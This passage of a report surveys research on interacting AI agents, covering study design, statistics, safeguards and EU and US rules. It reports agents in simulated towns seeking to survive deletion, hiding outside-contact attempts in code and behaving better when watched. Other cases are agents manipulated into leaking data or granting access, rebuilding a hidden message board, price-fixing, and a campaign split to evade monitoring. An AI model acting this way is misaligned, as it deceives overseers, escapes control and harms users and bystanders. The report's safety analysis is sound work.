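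Raw totals can also mislead when runs differ in length. Verdict's *Autonomous AI needs safeguards beyond model-level guardrails, study finds* reports 183 crimes in the first Grok town and 618 arsons and physical conflicts in the Gemini one. Grok's town lasted four days and Gemini's lasted 15, so the daily figures are about 46 for Grok and 41 for Gemini, even though Gemini's total is more than three times as high.

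### Suggestive tools and a secret language

The design of a simulated town can prompt the behaviour that researchers then report. In the first experiment, the agents' tools included "punch_agent" and "arson_building", and the researchers counted each successful use of these tools as a crime. The rules forbade these acts, but a model that finds an arson tool in an invented town may treat it as part of a game. Running the same town with neutral tool names would show how much the names matter.

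In the second experiment, the researchers planted a false claim that lawmakers were about to close the agents' world, and agents then explored ways to survive deletion. This raises a similar question, because the agents may have been continuing a familiar science-fiction plot. That would change the explanation for their behavior but wouldn't reduce the risk much, since an agent with real tools can still do damage while acting out a plot.

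The most publicised result, reported in Euronews' *AI chatbots developed a secret language that baffled humans, study says* (2026), was that the chatbots wrote messages the researchers could not understand. These made up nearly 55% of messages in Gemini's town at the peak, about 50% in GPT's and over 40% in Claude's. In Qwen's and Mistral's towns, the figure mostly stayed below 5%.

These percentages depend on the reader as well as the agents. In GPT's town, "clean null" came to mean that someone had checked for a signal and found none, a meaning an outsider could learn in a minute. A visitor to a hospital ward would also struggle to understand many of the staff's messages. To distinguish jargon from secrecy, researchers could give readers a glossary and measure how much they still don't understand.

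The evidence of concealment is better in Claude's town. The researchers had forbidden the agents to contact anyone outside the simulation. According to La Nación, the agents stopped using the word "contact" and kept trying to reach the outside world in code. Satya Nitta, the company's chief executive, said they appeared to behave when they noticed people were watching.

Emergence has a commercial interest in evidence that ordinary safeguards fail, because it promotes a technique that would require agents to prove mathematically that an action is safe before they take it. However, Akkil and colleagues released the prompts, settings and logs of the first experiment, so outsiders can check their analysis.

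### Why 200 people can count as 36

Members of a group influence one another, so a study of 200 people in groups contains less information than a study of 200 people who never meet. If every group has *m* members and there are *N* participants in all, the *effective sample size* is

*N*/[1 + (*m* − 1)*r*],

where *r* is the correlation between members of the same group, as in the formula for agents that fail together.

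For 20 groups of 10 people with a within-group correlation of 0.5, the effective sample size is 200 / (1 + 9 × 0.5), or about 36. Treating all 200 people as independent gives a margin of error less than half as wide as it should be.

| Design, with a correlation of 0.5 | Participants | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| 20 groups of 10 | 200 | 36 |
| 20 groups of 20 | 400 | 38 |
| 40 groups of 10 | 400 | 73 |

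When whole groups receive different treatments, such as an AI member or none, doubling the number of groups doubles the information, while doubling the size of each group adds almost none. When researchers compare people within the same group, the influences that members share partly cancel out.

The formula cannot help a study with only one group per condition, a weakness that Emergence's published results share with the tangram game.

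### Experiments with people

In a laboratory experiment, researchers randomly assign people to conditions that differ in one respect. With enough participants, any difference in behaviour between the groups probably comes from that one respect. Yasseri and colleagues point out that misleading some participants about whether their partner was a bot let the researchers in the 2019 prisoner's dilemma study separate the bot's skill from the effect of its label. If they had told everyone the truth, an unpopular label might have made a skilful bot look mediocre.

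These games are short and artificial, and participants may guess what the researchers hope to see. The driving study measured behaviour after the treatment ended, which helps a little, but five more rounds of a game do not show how people will behave at work a month later.

Randomised field experiments make the comparison in real work, as at Procter & Gamble. In these settings, people who receive an agent may affect those who do not, which statisticians call *interference*. In an office of ten, for example, five people might get a writing agent and each save two hours a week, while the other five each spend an extra hour a week checking AI-written drafts. Comparing the two groups would suggest that the agent saves each person three hours a week, but the office as a whole would save only five hours, or half an hour per person.

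Giving the agent to some whole teams and withholding it from others avoids much of this error, but it reduces the effective sample size because each team counts as one unit.

### Attacks, records and incidents

Red-teaming, such as the two-week test of Ash and the other agents, is better at showing that a system can fail than at showing that it is safe. One of those agents resisted more than 14 attempts at persuasion, but an agent with a 10% chance of giving in to each attempt would still resist 14 in a row about 23% of the time.

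Records of public platforms cover far more behaviour than any research team could stage, and collecting them does not change what people or agents do. But several causes usually operate at once and are hard to separate. Pierucci and colleagues list the platform's features, the mix of models, human intervention and timing among these causes. On Moltbook, researchers could not tell which posts a person had prompted.

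Incident investigators start from the harm and work backwards through logs, messages and interviews. They can explain a single case in detail, including mistakes that no experimenter would have thought to test for. But their evidence often depends on the operator's cooperation, and Shambaugh could offer only probabilities about who was behind the attack on him. Incident reports also don't show how common a failure is, because nobody writes up the thousands of times an agent does nothing after its pull request is rejected, and a quiet failure may never be discovered.

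### Moving models, AI coders and bystanders

AI companies update and retire their models, sometimes in the middle of a study. Bau Lab's (2026) timeline of the study of Ash and the other agents lists an upgrade six days after they went live, so the early and late failures may come from slightly different systems.

AI Village also changes which models take part. It has hosted 19 models, according to Tekofsky, and the staff removed OpenAI's o3 after it had spread invented information for months. They also lengthened the agents' working day. If the village gets more done than before, the reason could be better models, the removal of a disruptive one or the extra hours. Researchers can limit this problem by recording exact model versions and repeating a fixed set of test questions throughout the study. With an open model, they can also keep one copy unchanged.

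Many studies now produce too much text for people to read, so researchers have a language model classify it. This works poorly for rare behaviour unless someone checks the results. Suppose 100 of 10,000 messages contain a lie. A classifier that catches 90% of the lies and wrongly flags 5% of the honest messages would flag 90 lies and 495 honest messages, so only about 15% of its flags would be correct.

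Akkil and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash to flag possible lies, then checked each flagged message against the simulation's records. If an agent claimed to have no money, for example, they could look up its balance. Such checks remove false alarms but do not find the lies that Gemini missed. If Gemini is better at spotting one model's lies than another's, the second model will seem more honest than it is. Researchers therefore also need to read a random sample of unflagged messages from each model.

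Studies in real settings also affect people who never agreed to take part, as the Zurich experiment did. When researchers put an agent into a work chat, the members may have consented, but the customers whose emails those members paste into the chat have not. A simulation usually avoids this problem, unless its agents can reach the internet. The attempts at outside contact in Claude's town show why a written ban is not enough to protect bystanders.

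### Is it the model or the situation?

In Emergence's first experiment, Claude's agents committed no crimes in their own town but turned to theft and intimidation in the mixed one. Akkil and colleagues conclude that an agent's conduct depends partly on the population around it. Psychologists have long argued over whether character or circumstances better explain a person's behavior, and Ferrarotti and colleagues want to extend this debate to AI agents through an *interactionist paradigm*.

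Some studies describe each agent's next state as a function of what it observes in its surroundings and what it receives from the other agents. What it receives depends on the states of all the agents. Because the agents influence one another, cause and effect are hard to separate.

A benchmark built on this idea would place each model in several kinds of groups. These invented figures show how often an agent breaks a rule.

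| | Among cautious agents | Among aggressive agents |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1% of turns | 9% of turns |
| Model B | 8% of turns | 10% of turns |

A single safety score for each model would not show that Model A looks much safer among cautious agents but hardly any safer among aggressive ones.

One practical objection is that seven models can fill a town's ten places in 8,008 mixtures, each of which would need several runs. Researchers can test only a few mixtures, so they have to guess which ones matter.

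Another objection is that disposition and situation can be hard to distinguish, because an agent's behaviour depends on its instructions and saved memories as well as its model. An agent that has kept notes about hostile neighbours for a month may act aggressively in any setting, even though its model has not changed. It is unclear whether this aggression counts as disposition or situation. A benchmark could at least test the same model with and without the notes.

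Pierucci and colleagues pay more attention to the rules of interaction. They use the term *agentic microphysics* for the study of local exchanges in which one agent's output becomes another's input. They are interested in details such as who can address whom, what each agent can see, who goes first and what the agents remember. Designers can change all of these, so a harmful pattern that depends on one of them may have a simple remedy.

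One method starts with a specific risk and a hypothesis about the conditions that produce it. Researchers build those conditions in a simulation, see whether the problem appears and vary one condition at a time. They then test remedies and compare the results with records from real deployments. Pierucci and colleagues use this method to study *herding*, in which agents copy others' choices. In a simulated news feed modelled on Moltbook, they vary an item's number of likes separately from its position on the page. On the real site, popular items may also appear near the top, which makes the two influences hard to tell apart.

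The approach follows the social scientist Joshua Epstein's principle that explaining a social pattern requires reproducing it in a simulation. But reproducing a pattern shows only that certain conditions are enough to produce it. For example, agents might herd because they trust likes or because they all have the same taste, and the two causes need different remedies. Pierucci and colleagues therefore require evidence about the process as well as the outcome.

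They also want rules precise enough to determine what happens in the simulation. Older simulations met this standard because a few lines of code defined each agent. A language model's behavior also depends on its training, so a remedy that works with one model may fail with the next. Researchers therefore have to combine the two proposals by testing several sets of interaction rules, each with several models.

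Bichler and colleagues used part of this approach in their pricing experiments by changing one feature at a time, but the experiments lack matching records from a real market.

### A study of one workplace

Suppose a company with 60 teams of eight wants to know what happens when an agent joins its team chats. Many employees will already use AI privately, so the useful comparison is between two ways of providing the same agent. Thirty randomly chosen teams would have it in their shared chat, and the other thirty could consult it only in private. Teams that work closely together would get the same type of access, to limit the effect of one group's access on the other group's results.

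If the correlation within teams is 0.1, the 480 employees provide about as much information as 282 independent people. That is enough to detect a difference of about a third of a standard deviation four times out of five. Grouping teams together would reduce this precision somewhat, but measuring every team for a month beforehand would improve it.

Before the launch, a red team would attack the agent in a copy of the chat filled with invented data. The researchers would fix the model version for the six months of the study, or change it for everyone on the same day. They would publish their main measures in advance. These should include the hours people spend checking and correcting the agent's work, and how often colleagues ask each other for help.

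Employees could refuse to take part without their manager knowing, and the software would keep the messages of anyone who refused out of the agent's context. The agent would send nothing outside the company without a person's approval, and customers would be told that it might read what they write. To check any AI classifier, two people would classify a random sample of messages without knowing which version each team had.

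At the end of the study, the researchers would withdraw the shared agent from half of its teams for a month. If colleagues in those teams still asked each other for help less often than before the study, the agent would have changed a habit in a way that lasted after it was removed. The results would apply most directly to this company. All 60 teams share the same managers, pay and customs, so they amount to a single observation for predicting what would happen at other companies.

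## Which rules and designs make these interactions safer?

The agent in the proposed workplace study could not send anything outside the company without a person's approval. Standards bodies recommend this safeguard and several others. Experiments support some of them, while the evidence for others comes mainly from experience with ordinary software or from companies' accounts of their own practice.

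### Knowing which agent is acting, and for whom

The AI agent Ash gave administrative access to a researcher who had only copied its owner's display name. Websites can also mistake an agent for its owner, because people often give agents their own passwords. In a post titled *Back to the Future*, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology warns that nobody can then establish who carried out a transaction. It proposes giving each agent its own identifier and credentials, tied to the person or organisation that operates it.

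For example, Ana might want an agent to book a train. She logs in to the booking site herself and has it issue the agent a *token*, a digital pass that lasts an hour and works only for bookings. The site records that the agent made the booking for Ana. If something goes wrong, she can cancel the token without changing her password. Many websites already share access this way through a standard called OAuth 2.0. An ordinary token works for anyone who steals it, but newer methods also make the agent prove that it holds a secret key.

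NIST followed this post with ten principles, set out in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth et al., 2026). According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, an agent's access should be minimal, temporary and easy to revoke, and its actions should be recorded in a log it cannot alter. Current standards don't fully meet all ten principles, and NIST hasn't yet published its practical guide.

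The case for these methods comes mostly from ordinary computer security, where stolen long-lived keys have caused many serious incidents. Ash's behavior also supports them, since Ash rejected the impostor in the channel where it compared account numbers. But verifying identity doesn't by itself make an agent behave well. A verified owner could still have let MJ Rathbun publish its attack on Shambaugh, though Shambaugh would have known whom to contact.

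The main drawback of making every agent traceable to a person is the loss of privacy. Somebody who uses an agent to ask an embarrassing medical question, for example, would lose their anonymity. A company could hold the owners' names and release one only after a serious complaint, but people would have to trust that company.

### Permissions that follow the request

Jarvis showed a stranger an email containing its owner's bank details because it had the same access to the mailbox no matter who was asking. In its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) recommends that an agent never have more access than the person who authorises it. IMDA also prefers limits built into the software to instructions that the model may not follow.

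In a group chat, the software could go further and retrieve only information that the owner and everyone who will read the reply are allowed to see. The bank details would then never enter the model's context, so nobody could persuade the model to reveal them. Terminal 3, a data privacy company in Hong Kong, uses a similar design for its payroll agent. The agent receives a reference number for each employee, while separate protected hardware holds the salaries and account numbers.

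This protection is more reliable than a model's judgement, which can weaken during a long conversation, as happened when Claude Sonnet 5 was guarding confidential records.

An agent can reveal a secret by combining individually harmless facts. If all staff can see that a team's total pay was $400,000 before Lee left and $330,000 afterwards, an agent can work out that Lee earned $70,000. NIST's *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026) lists such combinations among its open questions, along with how to keep permissions minimal when nobody can fully predict what an agent will need to do. IMDA adds that current systems struggle with agents that serve several people or create further agents, so permission limits are least developed for the group settings that most need them.

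### Asking a person first

Some mistakes can't be undone, so IMDA recommends human approval before an agent permanently deletes data, sends messages or makes payments. The software should trigger the approval request, because an agent may not recognise when it needs help. *Agents of Chaos* places its agents at a level of autonomy where they can complete parts of a task but can't reliably tell when to hand over to a person. The request must also go to the right person, which didn't happen with Ash's request before the email reset.

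Dayos, a business software company, sorts its internal IT requests by risk. Its AI agent handles 60% of them alone, including password resets. For another 30%, the agent proposes a solution that an engineer must approve. It doesn't handle the remaining 10%, which includes security changes. The company saves $121,000 a year in licence fees. Its account in IMDA's framework shows that such a system is workable, but it gives no error rates, so it's unclear how much harm the system prevents.

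Approval becomes meaningless when an agent asks for it too often. Suppose an agent takes 200 actions a day, four of them irreversible. Its owner would need 50 minutes to check every action for 15 seconds, and after a week most owners would click "allow" without reading. Spending a minute on each irreversible action would take only four minutes. NIST calls the problem of too many requests *consent fatigue* and describes "flight plans", which let a person approve a planned set of actions in advance.

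IMDA suggests tracking how often reviewers reject a request and how quickly they answer. A low rejection rate could mean that the reviewers are careless or that the agent is good. An organisation could find out which by occasionally inserting a harmless test request that any careful reviewer would reject.

### Limits on speed and money

In Anthropic's experiment with a shared queue, agents asked for a place 30 times a second. A limit of one request a second would have cut those requests by about 97% without relying on the agents to hold back, though it wouldn't have settled whose job should go first.

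The best evidence for limits comes from Microsoft Research's test, where only the agents' action limits stopped the malicious message. The limits took effect too late to protect private data, but they kept costs from growing.

Terminal 3 limits spending in a similar way. Before each payroll run, the human resources director sets a ceiling of total salaries plus a margin, and the hardware blocks any larger transfer. If salaries total $200,000 and the margin is 5%, a faulty agent could exceed the payroll by at most $10,000. The ceiling alone wouldn't stop the agent from paying the wrong people.

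Strict limits can also block urgent work, and an owner can evade them by running more agents. Moltbook's human accounts had an average of 88 agents each, so a limit of ten posts an hour per agent would have allowed the average owner 880 posts an hour. A limit per owner would prevent this, but only if the site can tell which agents have the same owner.

### Forums and referees

Anthropic suggests a central forum as a remedy for the flooded queue but does not report testing one there. Its other experiments show that giving agents a place to talk is not enough. Groups of agents building a computer game had a forum, but those running on older models still failed to merge most of their changes. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, agents that could communicate all adopted the same strategy and stopped cooperating at the same moment, which reduced everyone's rewards. In the pricing game, sellers used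 their private channel to fix prices.

An arbiter agent makes decisions as well as passing on messages. In a system Anthropic describes, 45 agents searched for security flaws and reviewed each other's findings, and a separate arbiter then ruled on whether each flaw was real and new. The group found many flaws, but Anthropic doesn't report how the group would have done without the arbiter.

Referees who can see what the whole group is doing also have a better chance of catching harm that is spread across several agents. Anderson describes how a hacking group had Claude split a spying campaign into harmless-looking tasks for separate agents. Anthropic's monitoring failed to catch the harm in the divided tasks.

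The main objection is that agents may learn to hide their behaviour from whoever judges them. Anderson warns that adding an AI grader won't solve the problem if training still rewards the bad behaviour. Removing a channel may also help only temporarily. OpenAI once cleared its agents' secret message board without realising what it was, and the agents eventually set it up again.

### Reputation records

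People are more careful with a seller who has cheated others before. Anthropic points out that agents usually enter a market with no reputation to lose and no colleague who remembers them. The sellers of data-collecting programs exaggerated in this kind of market.

Even a simple record can help in principle. In its test with the lying scout, Anthropic used a benchmark rule that ignored a scout once two others had contradicted it. Newer models came closer to this benchmark than older ones, but each agent formed its own view of the scouts, so the test doesn't show whether a public record shared by many agents would work.

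A record deters cheating only if it is hard to escape. Suppose an honest record lets a seller charge $2 more per sale, and cheating once would bring in $50. If the bad record lasts for 100 sales, the seller loses $200, so cheating isn't profitable. If the seller can take a new name and earn a good record within ten sales, it loses only $20, so cheating is profitable. Tying the record to a verified owner makes it harder to start over under a new name, but favoring sellers with long records puts honest newcomers at a disadvantage.

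It is also unclear which agent a reputation record describes, because an owner can copy an agent or change its model overnight, and the new version may not deserve the old one's reputation. Records should at least rely on completed sales or checked work rather than on agents' votes. When agents on Microsoft's platform voted on each other's posts, many of them supported a false accusation.

### Mixing models and limiting the share of AI

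Using different models can keep one mistake from spreading through a whole group. Suppose two AI monitors each miss 10% of dangerous actions. If their errors are independent, both miss 1% of them. If they are copies that always make the same errors, both miss 10%, so the second adds nothing. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, both miss 5.5%. Since models from different companies share some errors, a mixed pair will probably miss fewer dangerous actions than two copies would, but more than 1%.

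Mixing different models may make it harder for them to work together, as happened with the agents that had American and Indian driving rules. Claude's agents also behaved worse in Emergence's mixed town than in their own. Mixing is therefore easier to justify for monitors, which can work separately, than for members of one team.

A community could also limit the share of AI members, so that people keep more influence over its words and customs. The tangram study is too small to suggest a safe limit. Limiting AI's share of messages may work better, since a single agent can write more than everyone else together.

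### What the law requires

The broadest of these disclosure rules is Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act. It has applied since 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026). An amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), came into force a week earlier. It postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems but did not change the substance of the disclosure duties, according to Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026).

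| Rule or standard | What it covers | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50(1) | Telling people that they are dealing with AI | Binding since 2 August 2026 |
| EU AI Act, Article 50(2) | Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content | Binding since 2 August for new systems and 2 December for older ones |
| EU rules for high-risk AI | Stricter duties for sensitive uses | Postponed to December 2027 at the earliest |
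| NIST AI Agent Standards Initiative | Security, identity and shared protocols for agents | Voluntary and still in development |
| Singapore's framework for agentic AI | Permissions, oversight, testing and accountability | Guidance, version 1.5 |

Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026) explains the later date for older systems, which passed only days ago.

Article 50(1) requires companies that develop AI systems to design those systems to tell people they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. Mishcon de Reya's *What the EU's final AI transparency guidelines mean for providers and deployers* (2026) reports that the Commission accepts this exception only where there is "almost no doubt left". The guidelines also require agents, such as those that make bookings or negotiate contracts, to disclose whom they are acting for (DLA Piper, 2026).

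One clear notice before an agent's first exchange with a person is usually enough. Someone who joins a group chat late would presumably need one too. Fines for breaking the EU AI Act can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The guidelines are not binding, but Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act Update* explains that the Commission wants them to shape how national authorities enforce the rules.

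These duties may not cover some social behaviour. GovAI's *Labeling of AI Agent Activity in Article 50*, written before the final guidelines, warned that people could mistake agents' likes and shares for human opinion. The final guidelines require marks on content that people can perceive, so it is unclear whether a "like" alone counts. Services that only host content aren't covered, although the Commission encourages them to preserve labels.

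US state laws on bots are narrower. California's Senate Bill 1001, passed in 2018, bans bots that hide their artificial identity to mislead people into a purchase or to influence their vote. That ban would not cover MJ Rathbun's attack or most of the Zurich experiment's debates. Utah's 2024 law on AI required businesses to disclose their use of generative AI to consumers who ask.

NIST launched an initiative on AI agent standards on 17 February 2026. Mondaq's *NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative* describes plans for industry-led standards, open protocols and security research. The initiative creates no legal duties, but voluntary standards can become important if large customers demand them or courts use them to judge whether a company was careful.

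Article 50 is too recent for anyone to know how well it works. TomWikiAssist's disclosure helped Wikipedia editors deal with the agent quickly. Labels are less effective against people determined to deceive, who can remove them or run an agent anonymously from another country.

### Who answers for an agent?

Ash's email reset harmed only its owner. Suppose it had also cost one of Chris's clients $5,000 because the client's urgent question got no reply.

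Chris is the most obvious person for the client to pursue. He gave Ash unrestricted use of its machine's command line and let people he hadn't vetted give it instructions. Under IMDA's framework, organisations remain accountable for the agents they deploy. A Canadian tribunal applied a similar principle in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), after a customer relied on a chatbot's wrong advice about fares. The airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, but the tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay. That decision doesn't bind other courts, and no stranger had manipulated the chatbot, but it suggests that Chris couldn't simply blame Ash.

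The client might also blame Moonshot AI, whose model treated a stranger's confirmation as sufficient. Moonshot could reply that it supplied a general-purpose model, and that Chris chose the tools and the people who could use them. The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product, but it applies only to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. It also wouldn't cover a purely financial loss like the client's.

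The case against the platforms is weaker. Discord only carried the messages, and OpenClaw's developers had warned against sharing an agent with people who might act against one another. A platform is more responsible when its own flaw causes the harm, as when Moltbook exposed the keys that let anyone post as someone else's agent.

A non-owner who pressed for the reset might share the blame too, especially if they knew what it would destroy. *Agents of Chaos* treats the division of responsibility as unresolved. Logs and verified identities would at least show who gave each order and who could have stopped it, though they wouldn't settle how to divide the blame.

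### Where the measures conflict

Labels can make an agent less effective, since people paired with a bot cooperated less when they believed it was a bot. In groups of four, though, the label made almost no difference. People may also care whom they are dealing with, even if a company could argue that hiding the label earns both sides more money. A general exemption from disclosure is therefore hard to justify on the evidence so far.

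Protecting a community can conflict with keeping it open. The Wikimedia Foundation wants people to reuse its material freely, but its bandwidth use grew by 50% from 2024 to 2025, partly because of bots, which accounted for 65% of its most expensive traffic. Blocking all automated visitors would also block search engines and useful research tools. The Foundation has called for agents to be identifiable, which would let sites choose more selectively which ones to block. It also wants AI companies to help repair the damage their agents cause.

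Site owners may also use identification to protect their own business. In November 2025, Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity over an agent that shopped using customers' accounts. Amazon objected that the agent didn't identify itself, while Perplexity argued that an agent should have the same rights as the customer who sends it. Identification would help Amazon stop harmful agents, but it would also help Amazon exclude agents that compete with its own.

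Researchers and companies also have to choose between a central referee and a market in which each participant decides whom to trust. A referee can see patterns that no single buyer would notice and stop an attack before it spreads. But its mistakes affect everyone, and a company that runs both the market and the referee could favour its own agents. Buyers who decide for themselves can reach different judgements, but they usually learn that a seller is dishonest only after somebody has lost money. Competition among AI sellers also doesn't reliably keep prices low.

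Sometimes a referee should not make the decision. A neutral referee could have made the Mythos 5 agents' contest between programming languages fairer, but the people who gave the orders should still have chosen the language.
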